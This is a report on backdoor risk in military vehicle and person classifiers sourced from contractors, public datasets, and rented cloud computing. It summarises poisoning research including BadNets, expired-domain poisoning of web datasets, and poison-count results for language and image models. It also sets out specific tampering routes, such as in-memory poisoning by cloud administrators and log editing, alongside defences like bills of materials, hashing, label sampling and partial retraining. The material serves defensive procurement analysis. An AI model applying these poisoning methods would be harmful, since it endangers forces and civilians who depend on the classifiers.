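# Backdoor risk in military classifiers built from outsourced and public machine-learning components

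## Backdoors and why militaries use outside components

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a machine-learning model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular marking in an image. Armed forces use classifiers, models that assign an input such as an image to one of a set of categories, to pick out vehicles and people in drone and satellite footage. In this report, classifiers include object detectors, which also locate what they label. Outside companies often supply the models, the labelled images or the computers. Any of these companies, or anyone who breaks into their systems, could plant a backdoor before the military receives the result.

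### How training produces a classifier

A classifier is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. An image enters as a list of pixel values, and the function returns one probability for each category; the category with the highest probability becomes the label. In a neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, the calculation runs through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, write one layer as

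$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the previous layer's output, a list of numbers, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers learned in training, and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. Engineers call the multipliers $w$ weights and the added terms $b$ biases, but "weights" often means both, as it does here. An image classifier can have millions of weights.

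Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. Developers gather a training set of images with their correct labels. A program runs the images through the network, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times. Write $\Theta$ for all the weights together, $F_\Theta$ for the classifier, and $x_i$ and $z_i$ for each of the $S$ training images and its label. Training then looks for

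$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$, the loss function, puts a number on each mismatch. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so programs search for a good approximation, and in 2017 even that often took weeks on many processors. Developers then check the finished model on validation images that they kept out of training.

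The formula does not test whether the labels are correct. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training images that carry a small marking and a false label. The program lowers the loss on those images too, so the weights encode a false rule about the marking alongside the legitimate rules. An attacker with access to the weights can also alter them directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists a third method, changing the design of the network.

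### Triggers and how to measure them

Gu and colleagues describe an attacker with two goals. The model must reach the accuracy the buyer demands on the buyer's own test images, or the buyer will reject it. It must also give a different output than an honestly trained model would on any input that contains the trigger.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme on detecting backdoors. Its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes a hypothetical military case in which a classifier separates possible soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker has trained it to treat anyone wearing a military patch, including troops, as a civilian. The classifier would label everyone else as before.

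IARPA adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use for this to work. If the patch turned up in everyday footage, the errors would accumulate and users would become suspicious. An attacker therefore wants a trigger they can put into the scene themselves, or one that already exists in the world but is present only when they want the effect.

Clean accuracy measures how well a model meets the first of the attacker's goals, which is also the buyer's. It is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model labels correctly. Write $F(x)$ for the label that the model gives to image $x$. For a test set $D$ of trigger-free images with true labels $z$,

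$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,z) \in D} \mathbf{1}[F(x) = z]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. For a set $T$ of images with the trigger, and $t(x)$ for the label that the attacker wants on image $x$,

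$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}[F(x) = t(x)]$$

The set $T$ should exclude images whose true label is already the attacker's target, since a model without a backdoor would usually give that label too. If the attacker only wants to cause errors, any wrong label counts as a success.

Suppose a vehicle classifier labels 1,900 of 2,000 ordinary drone images correctly, and labels 97 of 100 tank images containing the trigger as civilian lorries. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its attack success rate is 97%. The buyer can measure the clean accuracy but not the attack success rate, because that takes images with the trigger, and only the attacker knows what the trigger is. Triggers that appear in the test images by chance are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If one test image in a thousand contained the trigger and the model got every one of those wrong, the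 measured accuracy would fall from 95% to about 94.9%, a drop several times smaller than the sampling error of about half a percentage point on a test of 2,000 images.

### Adversarial examples and malicious code

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, often by changes too slight for a person to notice. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in honestly trained models, and Reese and colleagues describe backdoors as their intentional counterpart. An attacker who relies on adversarial examples has to search for patterns that happen to defeat the existing model, and can use only those. Planting a backdoor requires earlier access, while others are still collecting the data, training the model or delivering it, but it lets the attacker choose any trigger, including one that looks unremarkable.

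Defences against adversarial examples may therefore leave backdoors in place. Gu and colleagues expected this, reasoning that neural networks are partly meant to recognise some property of an input and treat that input specially.

Outside components can also carry ordinary malicious code, which differs from a backdoor in a classifier. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how an attacker in 2018 stole the password of the author of SSH Decorator, a public code library for securing connections between computers. The attacker then edited the library to send out users' secret keys. Code of this kind makes a computer do something it should not do at all, such as copy a key or open a connection, and a programmer who finds the malicious lines can read and delete them.

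A backdoor in the weights changes only the numbers and adds no instructions, so the computer carries out the same multiplications and additions as it would for a clean model. If the buyer has fixed the network's design, as Gu and colleagues assume, the attacker has to encode the hidden rule in the same number of weights, so the file need not be any larger. A malware scan of a model file is worth running, but passing it is no evidence that the weights are free of backdoors.

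### Why armed forces rely on outsiders

A military could avoid much of this exposure by labelling its own images and training its own models on its own machines. But Reese and colleagues observe that many organisations get models from vendors or open repositories, or adapt existing ones, and often know little or nothing about the original training data and process.

Militaries use outside components partly because computing secure enough for classified imagery is harder to obtain than raw processing power. Processing power is probably not the main obstacle, since a vehicle classifier needs far less of it than a large language model. The UK Parliament's Defence Committee was told that a lack of suitable secure infrastructure was a comparative weakness for Britain, according to its report *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). The Ministry of Defence had missed its 2022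 target for a cloud able to handle Secret data, although an official told the committee that an on-premises version had been running since early 2023.

The United States has turned to commercial providers. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) trace the shift to 2018, when the Pentagon conceded that its own information systems lagged far behind its needs. In 2022, the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

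Labelled data is scarce even where footage is plentiful. Much of what the British armed forces collect is not ready to be used for training, and contractors or allies hold some of the rest. The UK Parliament committee heard that labelling is slow and costly because the people who do it need security clearance. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Norwegian defence researchers, notes that a military short of good labelled data may have to train on openly accessible data or tune an existing model. Its experiments deal with detecting network intrusions, but militaries short of labelled imagery face the same choice. The public collection ImageNet has more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures, and Lohn points out that developers tend to start from it and add only what their own application needs.

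A military that uses its own footage may still pay outsiders to label it. The US Army has spent more than $100 million since 2021 on labelling by Scale AI, according to Toh and Ayoub. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, gave a rival firm, Enabled Intelligence, a labelling contract worth up to $700 million. Part of the work is turning the agency's satellite and drone footage into training data.

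Technical staff are also scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office audit of five agencies including the Pentagon, officials at all five reported limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Agencies need these experts to write requirements, compare bids and check performance after awarding a contract. The shortage pushes a military towards suppliers and also weakens its ability to examine what they deliver.

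British witnesses told the UK Parliament committee about similar problems. They said public-sector salaries for AI specialists were well below the market rate, though the ministry has since introduced a pay framework that can add up to £18,000 a year for some grades. The research institute RAND Europe told the committee that technical knowledge was concentrated in the ministry's laboratory and its AI centre, while purchasing decisions were made elsewhere.

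Sometimes the supplier also owns the system. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone and satellite footage, and the project led to the Maven Smart System, a platform for command and targeting. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that taxpayers funded the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They argue that a military that mostly rents its AI has limited capacity to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, argues that such licences also discourage the armed forces from building their own know-how. Reliance on the platform has grown. An AI chief quoted by Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

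Toh and Mullins are critics of this policy, but the auditors found related difficulties. Officials on the NGA's Maven programme told GAO that they had struggled to decide which intellectual property and data rights to secure before signing contracts, and that they still wanted training after a two-day meeting on the subject. These rights matter for backdoors because a buyer without a right to the weights may be unable to inspect them.

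Replacing a supplier can also be slow. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred the AI company Anthropic from federal contracts in a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. In October, according to Toh and Mullins, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The dispute was not about sabotage, but a military that found a backdoor in a component it used widely could face a similar delay.

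Militaries will keep using outside suppliers because they offer advantages. Toh and Mullins accept that buying commercial technology can save money and free resources for core defence work. GAO found that buying AI as a continuing service is often preferable to buying a product, because models need repeated assessment after delivery.

### A ministry with three offers

Suppose that a defence ministry wants a classifier to recognise vehicles in drone imagery and has three offers.

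- Under Offer A, a contractor delivers a finished model. The contractor's staff, the firms that label its images, the publishers of any public components it uses, or an intruder in any of their systems could tamper with it.
- Under Offer B, the ministry sends its own data to a rented cloud for training. An employee of the cloud provider, or an intruder who controls the rented machines, could change the data, the training program or the finished weights.
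- Under Offer C, the ministry downloads a public pretrained model, one that others have already trained on general data, and fine-tunes it in house, which means training it further on a smaller set of the ministry's own images. The model's publisher, a contributor to its original training data, or anyone able to replace the file on the hosting site could have planted a backdoor before the download.

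Offers B and C resemble the two situations Gu and colleagues analysed, in which a user either outsources training or adapts a model from an online repository. Offer A gives the outsider more freedom than either, because the contractor can choose the training data and network design as well as the weights. It is also the only offer under which the ministry might never hold the weights, since the contractor could supply a sealed model that returns only labels.

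## Tracing the data, labels, software and computing behind a classifier

To judge whether someone could have planted a backdoor, a buyer first lists everything that shaped the model and everyone who could have changed it. For a vehicle classifier, the list covers the images and their labels, the training program and its code libraries, any pretrained weights, the computers, the subcontractors behind each of these, and any updates after delivery. The Atlantic Council's think-tank report *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) warns against focusing on one component at a time, as policymakers did with training data around 2017 and with model weights more recently.

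### Who could alter each component

The table lists the main components, who could tamper with each, and the checks available to a buyer. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

| Component | Who could alter it | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's own footage | Staff and contractors who store, select or crop it | Compare each file's hash with one taken at collection |
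| Public images | The publisher, or whoever now owns the web address | Compare hashes with the publisher's originals, if the publisher provides any |
| Labels | Labellers, their supervisors, anyone with access to the labelling tool | Have cleared staff relabel a random sample |
| Training program | Its developers, the cloud provider | Read the code and approve one fixed version |
| Code libraries | Volunteer maintainers, or someone publishing under a look-alike name | Install only approved versions from an internal copy |
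| Pretrained weights | The publisher, contributors to its data, the hosting site | Confirm that the file is the publisher's, then scan it |
| Rented computers | The provider's staff, intruders, sometimes other customers | Repeat part of the training, or ask for proof from protected hardware |
| Subcontractors | Their own staff and suppliers | Require their names and apply the same checks to their work |
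| Later updates | Anyone in the rows above | Treat each update as a new model |

The ministry cannot compile a complete list of the people who contributed to a classifier. Lohn examined a hypothetical language application and counted almost a thousand contributors to just one of its libraries. The ministry can still record which organisations supplied each component and which of them could change it without anyone else reviewing the change.

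Code libraries have the longest record of real attacks. Lohn reports that between 2017 and 2020, attackers uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the main site for sharing Python code, at least 40 times under names that resembled those of popular libraries. In 2016 a student used the same trick to reach 23 US government accounts and two US military accounts. Updates to a legitimate library can also introduce malicious code. The volunteer behind Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, grew tired of it and handed it to another volunteer, who immediately added code to steal Bitcoin. A buyer who had approved the library before the handover would not have reviewed the new maintainer's code.

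### An AI bill of materials for Offer B

An AI bill of materials lists the data, models, software and suppliers used to make an AI system. In 2023, a senior US Army acquisition official called such lists "critical for us" and asked companies what they should contain, according to C4ISRNET's *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (2023). According to the security company Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), the Army wanted a detailed list of everything needed to build, train, validate and configure a model.

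The Army then met defence contractors and turned to a shorter "AI summary card", according to C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler ‘baseball cards’*. Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* reports that the Army also planned to build up its own capacity to check for bad code and poisoned data. Contractors may be more willing to supply a card of key figures, but a buyer cannot tell from it who labelled the images unless the card includes that information.

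Public models come with even less documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate component lists for 97,940 models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The lists named a training dataset for 39% of the models and gave information about training for none. Almost every list had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. The lack of training information may partly reflect limits in what the tool can extract, and most of the models were text generators. Even so, a buyer should not expect to assemble a useful list from public documentation alone.

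The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, has agreed on voluntary minimum contents for a list of an AI system's components. For each dataset, the list should give the origin, collection method, labelling steps, software used to create it and a hash. For each model, it should give the producer, the earlier models it derives from, the type of training and a hash of the weights. Whoever compiles the list signs it and writes "unknown" where a version number or hash is unavailable.

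The group's infrastructure entries cover the software and hardware on which the finished system runs. They do not clearly cover the machines that trained it, which under Offer B are the ministry's main concern, so the ministry has to add them. Suppose that it has 50,000 labelled drone images and writes its own training program. Its list might look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry | Evidence the ministry holds |
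|---|---|---|
| List | Version 1.0, written and signed by the ministry | Its own signature |
| Training images | 50,000 frames from the ministry's drones | Hash of every frame, taken before labelling |
| Labels | Company L, which passed a third of the work to Company M | Record of who labelled each frame; cleared staff relabelled 7,000 |
| Test images | 2,000 frames that never left the ministry | Labels by ministry staff |
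| Training program | Written in house | Reviewed code and its hash |
| Libraries | 60 packages with fixed versions | Stored copies and their hashes |
| Starting weights | None; training starts from random numbers | The program's settings |
| Training computers | Cloud provider P, one data centre, 3–5 March | Provider's invoice and logs |
| Administrators with access during the run | Unknown | None; the provider declined to name them |
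| Finished weights | Version 1.0 | Hash taken on download |
| Updates | None so far | – |

The last few entries are the weakest, because the ministry can prove a good deal about what it sent to the cloud but very little about what happened there. The G7 group cautions that such a list does not secure a supply chain on its own and has to feed into other security tools.

### What hashes and signatures prove

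Several entries in the ministry's list depend on hashes. A hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. If two people compute $H$ for their copies of a file and get the same string, they can be practically certain the copies are identical, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash using a modern hash function. Changing one pixel or one weight produces a completely different string.

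A hash helps only if the buyer gets it from somewhere the attacker does not control. An intruder who replaces a model file on a website can also replace the hash posted beside it. Digital signatures deal with this by having the publisher sign the hash with a secret key, which lets anyone verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since somebody with the secret key signed it.

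A digital signature does not show that a file was free of tampering when the publisher signed it. If a labeller planted false labels in January and the publisher signed the dataset in February, the signature is valid and the false labels remain. International guidance, including NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, makes the same point about checksums and hashes. Someone who steals the publisher's secret key can also sign a tampered file.

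The ministry can check its images against a hash it computed before sending them away, but it can't do the same for the trained weights, because nobody knows what they should be until training produces them. A hash taken when the weights are downloaded can reveal later changes to the file, but not earlier tampering.

### Poisoned images from public collections

Researchers studying data poisoning long assumed that an attacker could insert altered examples into a training set, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could insert them.

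Publishers distribute many of the largest image collections as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that their owners have stopped paying for. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put a different picture at the old address, and later users will download that picture with the original caption.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of poisoning ten collections by buying expired domains that hosted their images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, 0.12% of Conceptual 12M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of faces. Older collections are generally easier to poison because more of their domains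 have expired. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because its publishers had taken nearly a year to assemble it, long enough for some domains to expire.

The attack also depends on somebody downloading the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, served no pictures and counted the requests. In six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

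To test the effect, the researchers replaced pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, made the model mislabel one chosen image in 60% of attempts. This falls short of a backdoor because the attacker must choose the image in advance, whereas a backdoor trigger works on any image that contains it. The attacker also could not write the captions and had to find domains whose existing captions suited the purpose.

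Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already done this and found none. They recommended that publishers distribute a hash of each picture, and the publishers of six of the ten collections did so. The publishers of one LAION collection issued hashes of the web addresses and captions, which do not protect the pictures. Two face collections had hashes of the pictures themselves, but almost none of the download programs checked them.

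Strict checking also rejects legitimate pictures, because website owners resize and re-encode them for ordinary reasons. By April 2022, about five months after the release of LAION-400M, 175 million of its pictures had changed noticeably. A user who rejected every changed picture would have lost more than 40% of the collection.

Under Offer B, the ministry trains on its own footage and avoids this route. The risk returns if the ministry adds public pictures to cover vehicles it has rarely filmed. In that case, it should download the pictures once, review them, and keep that copy.

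### How many poisoned images an attacker needs

The best-known recent evidence concerns language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

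These figures do not apply directly to a vehicle classifier, but image classifiers can be about as easy to poison. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and 100 to 150 images in the larger Tiny-ImageNet collection. They added a trigger to each chosen image and changed its label to the attacker's target. Averaged over two kinds of trigger and three collections, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time, and accuracy on clean images held up. Their simulated attacker could see the whole dataset and choose images that covered its full variety, but knew nothing about the model or how the victim would train it.

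Whether the attacker controls the labels makes a large difference to an attack's success. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker alters images but leaves their correct labels in place, so a reviewer sees nothing wrong. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), two standard methods reached success rates of only 17% and 28% on Tiny-ImageNet with 0.25% of the images poisoned, a larger share than Yang and colleagues used. The paper's own methods aim to improve on these rates, so the low figures do not guarantee safety.

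Other results are mixed. In tests on models trained on captioned pictures, *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found that attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off, which again suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. But for a model that answers questions about pictures, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three kinds of backdoor failed completely when 0.1% of the training data carried them.

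*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough to backdoor some simple models. The attacker needs to know the size of the training set and the training method. The proof allows the sample to have values far outside the normal range, which a simple check might catch. Much smaller values sufficed in the paper's tests, but it did not study whether a defender would notice the poisoned sample.

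Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer an explanation. Let $\pi$ be the share of one category's training images that the attacker has poisoned, and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger, roughly how far it changes an image. A linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, picks up the trigger as a small shift in its weights proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A test image with the trigger differs from a normal one by $\alpha$ in the same direction, so the total push towards the wrong label is proportional to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. To keep the push constant while poisoning fewer images, the attacker needs

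$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

Modern networks also learn their own features, meaning the patterns they respond to. In the model that Seddik and Seddik analysed, a single artificial neuron with a squared term, the poisoned images teach the neuron to respond to the trigger itself. The push then grows with $\pi\alpha^4$, and the requirement falls to

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many images needs a trigger ten times stronger against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the feature-learning model. If the clean data grows twentyfold and the number of poisoned images stays the same, the trigger needs to be only about 2.1 times stronger against the feature-learning model. The attacker had the same advantage against real networks on CIFAR-10 and two other small image datasets.

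In this theory, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned share, so halving that share cuts the loss to a quarter. This fits the finding that ordinary tests miss such attacks. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) had already reported that none of its poisoned image-and-caption models scored significantly worse on ordinary images.

### Labelling contractors

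These results suggest that an attacker might need to poison between 20 and a few hundred of the ministry's 50,000 images. One labeller who handles 1,000 images could poison that many alone. The Atlantic Council notes that access controls and encryption offer no protection against poisoning in general, and they offer none here because the labeller has permission to set the labels.

Yang and colleagues' attacker edits both the images and the labels. The ministry can stop a labelling company from altering the training images by keeping its original frames and taking back only the labels. The company would then have to find frames that already contain a suitable trigger, such as a common roof marking, and label those vehicles falsely. That may still be possible, but with a narrower choice of triggers.

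Cleared staff can also relabel a random sample. If $k$ of $N$ images have false labels and staff check $m$ of them, the chance of drawing at least one of the false ones is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

If 20 of 50,000 images have false labels, a check of 500 images has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The ministry would have to check about 7,000 images for a 95% chance, which is why that number appears in its bill of materials. If the attacker needs 100 false labels, checking about 1,500 images gives the same 95% chance.

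Finding a false label does not prove sabotage. If honest labellers get 1% of 50,000 images wrong, they will make about 500 mistakes, and reviewers could easily overlook 20 deliberate ones among them. Reviewers should look for a pattern, such as one person repeatedly giving tanks the same wrong label, or a visible feature that the mislabelled vehicles share. They can trace errors to a person only if the company records who labelled each image, including at its subcontractors. Checking labels does not help against a clean-label attack, in which the labels are correct, but the attacker must edit images to carry it out.

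The danger from labelling companies remains mostly theoretical. Souly and colleagues observe that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning web data. Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet seen hidden triggers in real-world use, and their survey of threats describes no case of a labelling firm or other contractor planting one in a military model. NCSC New Zealand and its partners assert in their guidance that attackers are already poisoning training data, but they name no victim. The lack of public cases is only weak reassurance, because armed forces might keep such a case secret and a working backdoor could go unnoticed. Neither the US Army's labelling contract with Scale AI nor the NGA's with Enabled Intelligence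 is evidence of tampering.

### Tampering with rented computing

Under Offer B, even a perfectly labelled dataset goes to machines that somebody else controls. Anyone with an administrator's powers over them could interfere at several points in the training run:

- They could change the stored images or labels after the upload. The training program can detect this by checking hashes, unless they have changed the program too.
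- They could leave the stored files alone and add poisoned images in the computer's memory as the program loads each batch. The files would still match their hashes afterwards.
- They could alter the training program or one of its libraries so that it also minimises the loss on images with the trigger.
- They could wait for the run to finish and then train the weights a little further on poisoned images before the ministry downloads them.
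- They could edit the logs to hide any of this.

Encryption protects data on its way to the cloud provider and in storage. In ordinary cloud training, however, the machine has to decrypt the images to use them, and an administrator can access them then.

Intruders have realistic ways to reach AI data and weights. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz got into the software firm SAP's AI service, which many customers share. Insecure default settings let the researchers gain wider permissions and move through the system to customers' private AI files. Wiz found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face. These were controlled tests, and SAP has since fixed the flaws, but an attacker with the same access could have changed data or weights.

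The nearest public case of a sabotaged training run involves an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to a Chinese news report cited by Reuters, the intern interfered with the company's model training by manipulating code. Few details are public, and Reese and colleagues treat it as an allegation. They also stress that an organisation that trains models on its own machines faces many of the same threats from intruders and staff. By training in-house, the ministry would gain control over who has access, but it would still have to secure the machines.

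Reese and colleagues suggest borrowing measures from Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system that gives staff access only to what their job requires, checks every user continuously and frequently replaces its computing environments. Restricting access would also help with training, but replacing environments would help less because it removes an intruder's software without repairing weights the intruder has already changed.

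### Checking a training run

Training logs are the easiest evidence to get. They usually record the loss and accuracy at regular intervals, the program's settings and who logged in. They can reveal careless tampering, such as an unexplained restart or an extra hour of computing. But 20 poisoned images among 50,000 would barely move the average loss, and someone who controls the machine can write whatever they like in its logs. If the machine sends each entry to the ministry immediately, an intruder cannot rewrite earlier entries but can still send false ones.

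Partial retraining gives stronger evidence. The provider saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular points in training and records which images it used between them. The ministry loads one checkpoint on its own machine, repeats the training up to the next, and compares its weights with the provider's. The ministry asks for the hash of each checkpoint as soon as it is saved, to stop the provider from inventing a clean training history later.

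If someone tampered with one of 100 training segments and the ministry repeats ten at random, it has a 10% chance of repeating the tampered one. It should always repeat the last segment and confirm that the result matches the delivered weights, because an attacker has good reason to tamper late. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor in a language model.

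The comparison is also inexact. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences build up, so the ministry has to accept small mismatches. A small enough manipulation could stay within that margin. If the labels were already false before the upload, repeating the training honestly also reproduces the backdoor.

Researchers have worked since at least 2021 on turning such records into formal proofs of training, which would let a buyer verify a run with much less computing than repeating it would take. Seddik and Seddik caution that some estimates of how much checking is enough assume models that do not learn their own features. They find that those estimates understate how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor in a modern network, so a ministry that relied on them might check too little.

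Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the machine's administrator. The processor computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key built into the chip. The ministry can then verify that its own program ran unaltered.

Erfan and colleagues list several research tools that apply this idea or a related one to AI. AICert produces a hardware-backed proof that links the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. Atlas combines sealed environments with a public-style log that records each stage of a model's life. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials during training.

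Proof from protected hardware comes closest of all these checks to covering what happens inside the rented machine, including changes to images in memory. The ministry would still have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a flaw in the design. The proof would also not show whether someone had deliberately mislabeled the data or hidden malicious code in a library that the ministry itself approved.

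A vehicle classifier may be small enough for the ministry to avoid the problem by doing the final training run on its own secure machine. It could still rent the cloud for the many runs needed to compare designs and settings, then discard the weights from those runs and field the ones it trained itself.

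## Assessing a classifier trained by an outside supplier

Under Offer A, the contractor controls all of the training. The ministry's usual safeguard is an acceptance test, which measures the delivered classifier's accuracy on labelled images the ministry has kept private. Gu and colleagues suggest that the required accuracy might come from a contract, experience of the task, or a simpler model trained in house.

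An accuracy test leaves room for a backdoor because it covers only images like those in the test set. In a network with millions of weights, many different combinations of weights can give the same accuracy but may produce different labels for images that rarely occur. The contractor can choose weights that label ordinary footage well but give a false label whenever a certain marking appears on a vehicle. The contractor can do this without the ministry's test images, because the network's score on any similar set of images will be close to its score on the ministry's.

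### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues first tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST pictures. A special rule for bright corners therefore did not conflict with anything the network had to learn about digits.

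A clean network, trained without the backdoor, labelled 99.5% of the digits correctly. The researchers then added copies of training pictures with the trigger and a false label, and trained a new network of the same design. In one series, they tested backdoors that turned one chosen digit into another, covering all 90 pairs. The error rate on ordinary digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's, and was sometimes slightly lower. The attack success rate was at least 99.9% for every pair. They also trained a network to add one to every digit's label when the trigger was present. The attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, and the network's error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the clean network.

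Their experiment on street signs is closer to the ministry's task. An object detector found signs in photographs taken from a car and sorted them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note and placed on the lower part of the sign. The attacker wanted the detector to classify stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs.

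| Model | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow-square backdoor | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb backdoor | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower backdoor | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers also put a yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph is weak evidence about physical triggers in general, but it showed that a backdoor trained on digitally edited pictures could respond to a real object.

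A separate backdoor, also triggered by a yellow square, was designed only to cause errors. The backdoored detector correctly labelled 1.3% of the signs with the trigger, while a detector without the backdoor correctly labelled 82.0% of the same images. On signs without the trigger, the backdoored detector's accuracy was 86.4%, 3.6 percentage points below the other detector's.

Gu and colleagues judged the average clean accuracies close enough to pass a buyer's test. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target category, fell further, by 3.6 to 12 points. A buyer who sets an accuracy requirement for each category is therefore more likely to reject a clumsy backdoor than one who sets only an average. With 500 speed-limit signs in the test set, the sampling error would be under two points, so a 12-point shortfall would stand out.

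The ministry would still have to know how accurate an honestly trained model should be. The researchers had one for comparison, but the ministry would have only the contractor's model. It could train a simpler model in-house and demand at least that accuracy, but a skilled contractor can comfortably exceed that minimum even with a backdoor in its model. A contractor who noticed a drop in accuracy in one category could also retrain with different settings until the drop shrank.

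The researchers also compared the detector's internal activity on images with and without the trigger, and found three groups of artificial neurons in one of its later layers that were active only when the trigger was present. A ministry that does not know the trigger cannot make that comparison, even if it has the weights. The researchers then fine-tuned one of these detectors for Swedish signs and found that the backdoor partly survived, which matters for Offer C.

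### The chance that a test image contains the trigger

Let $p$ be the share of ordinary images that happen to contain the trigger, and $n$ the number of images in the acceptance test. If the images are independent of one another, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

which is close to $np$ when $np$ is small. Suppose that one ordinary image in a million contains the trigger and the ministry tests 10,000 images. Then

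$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger even once, the ministry would need about three million labelled images. Frames from the same flight tend to show the same vehicles, so the real number would probably be higher.

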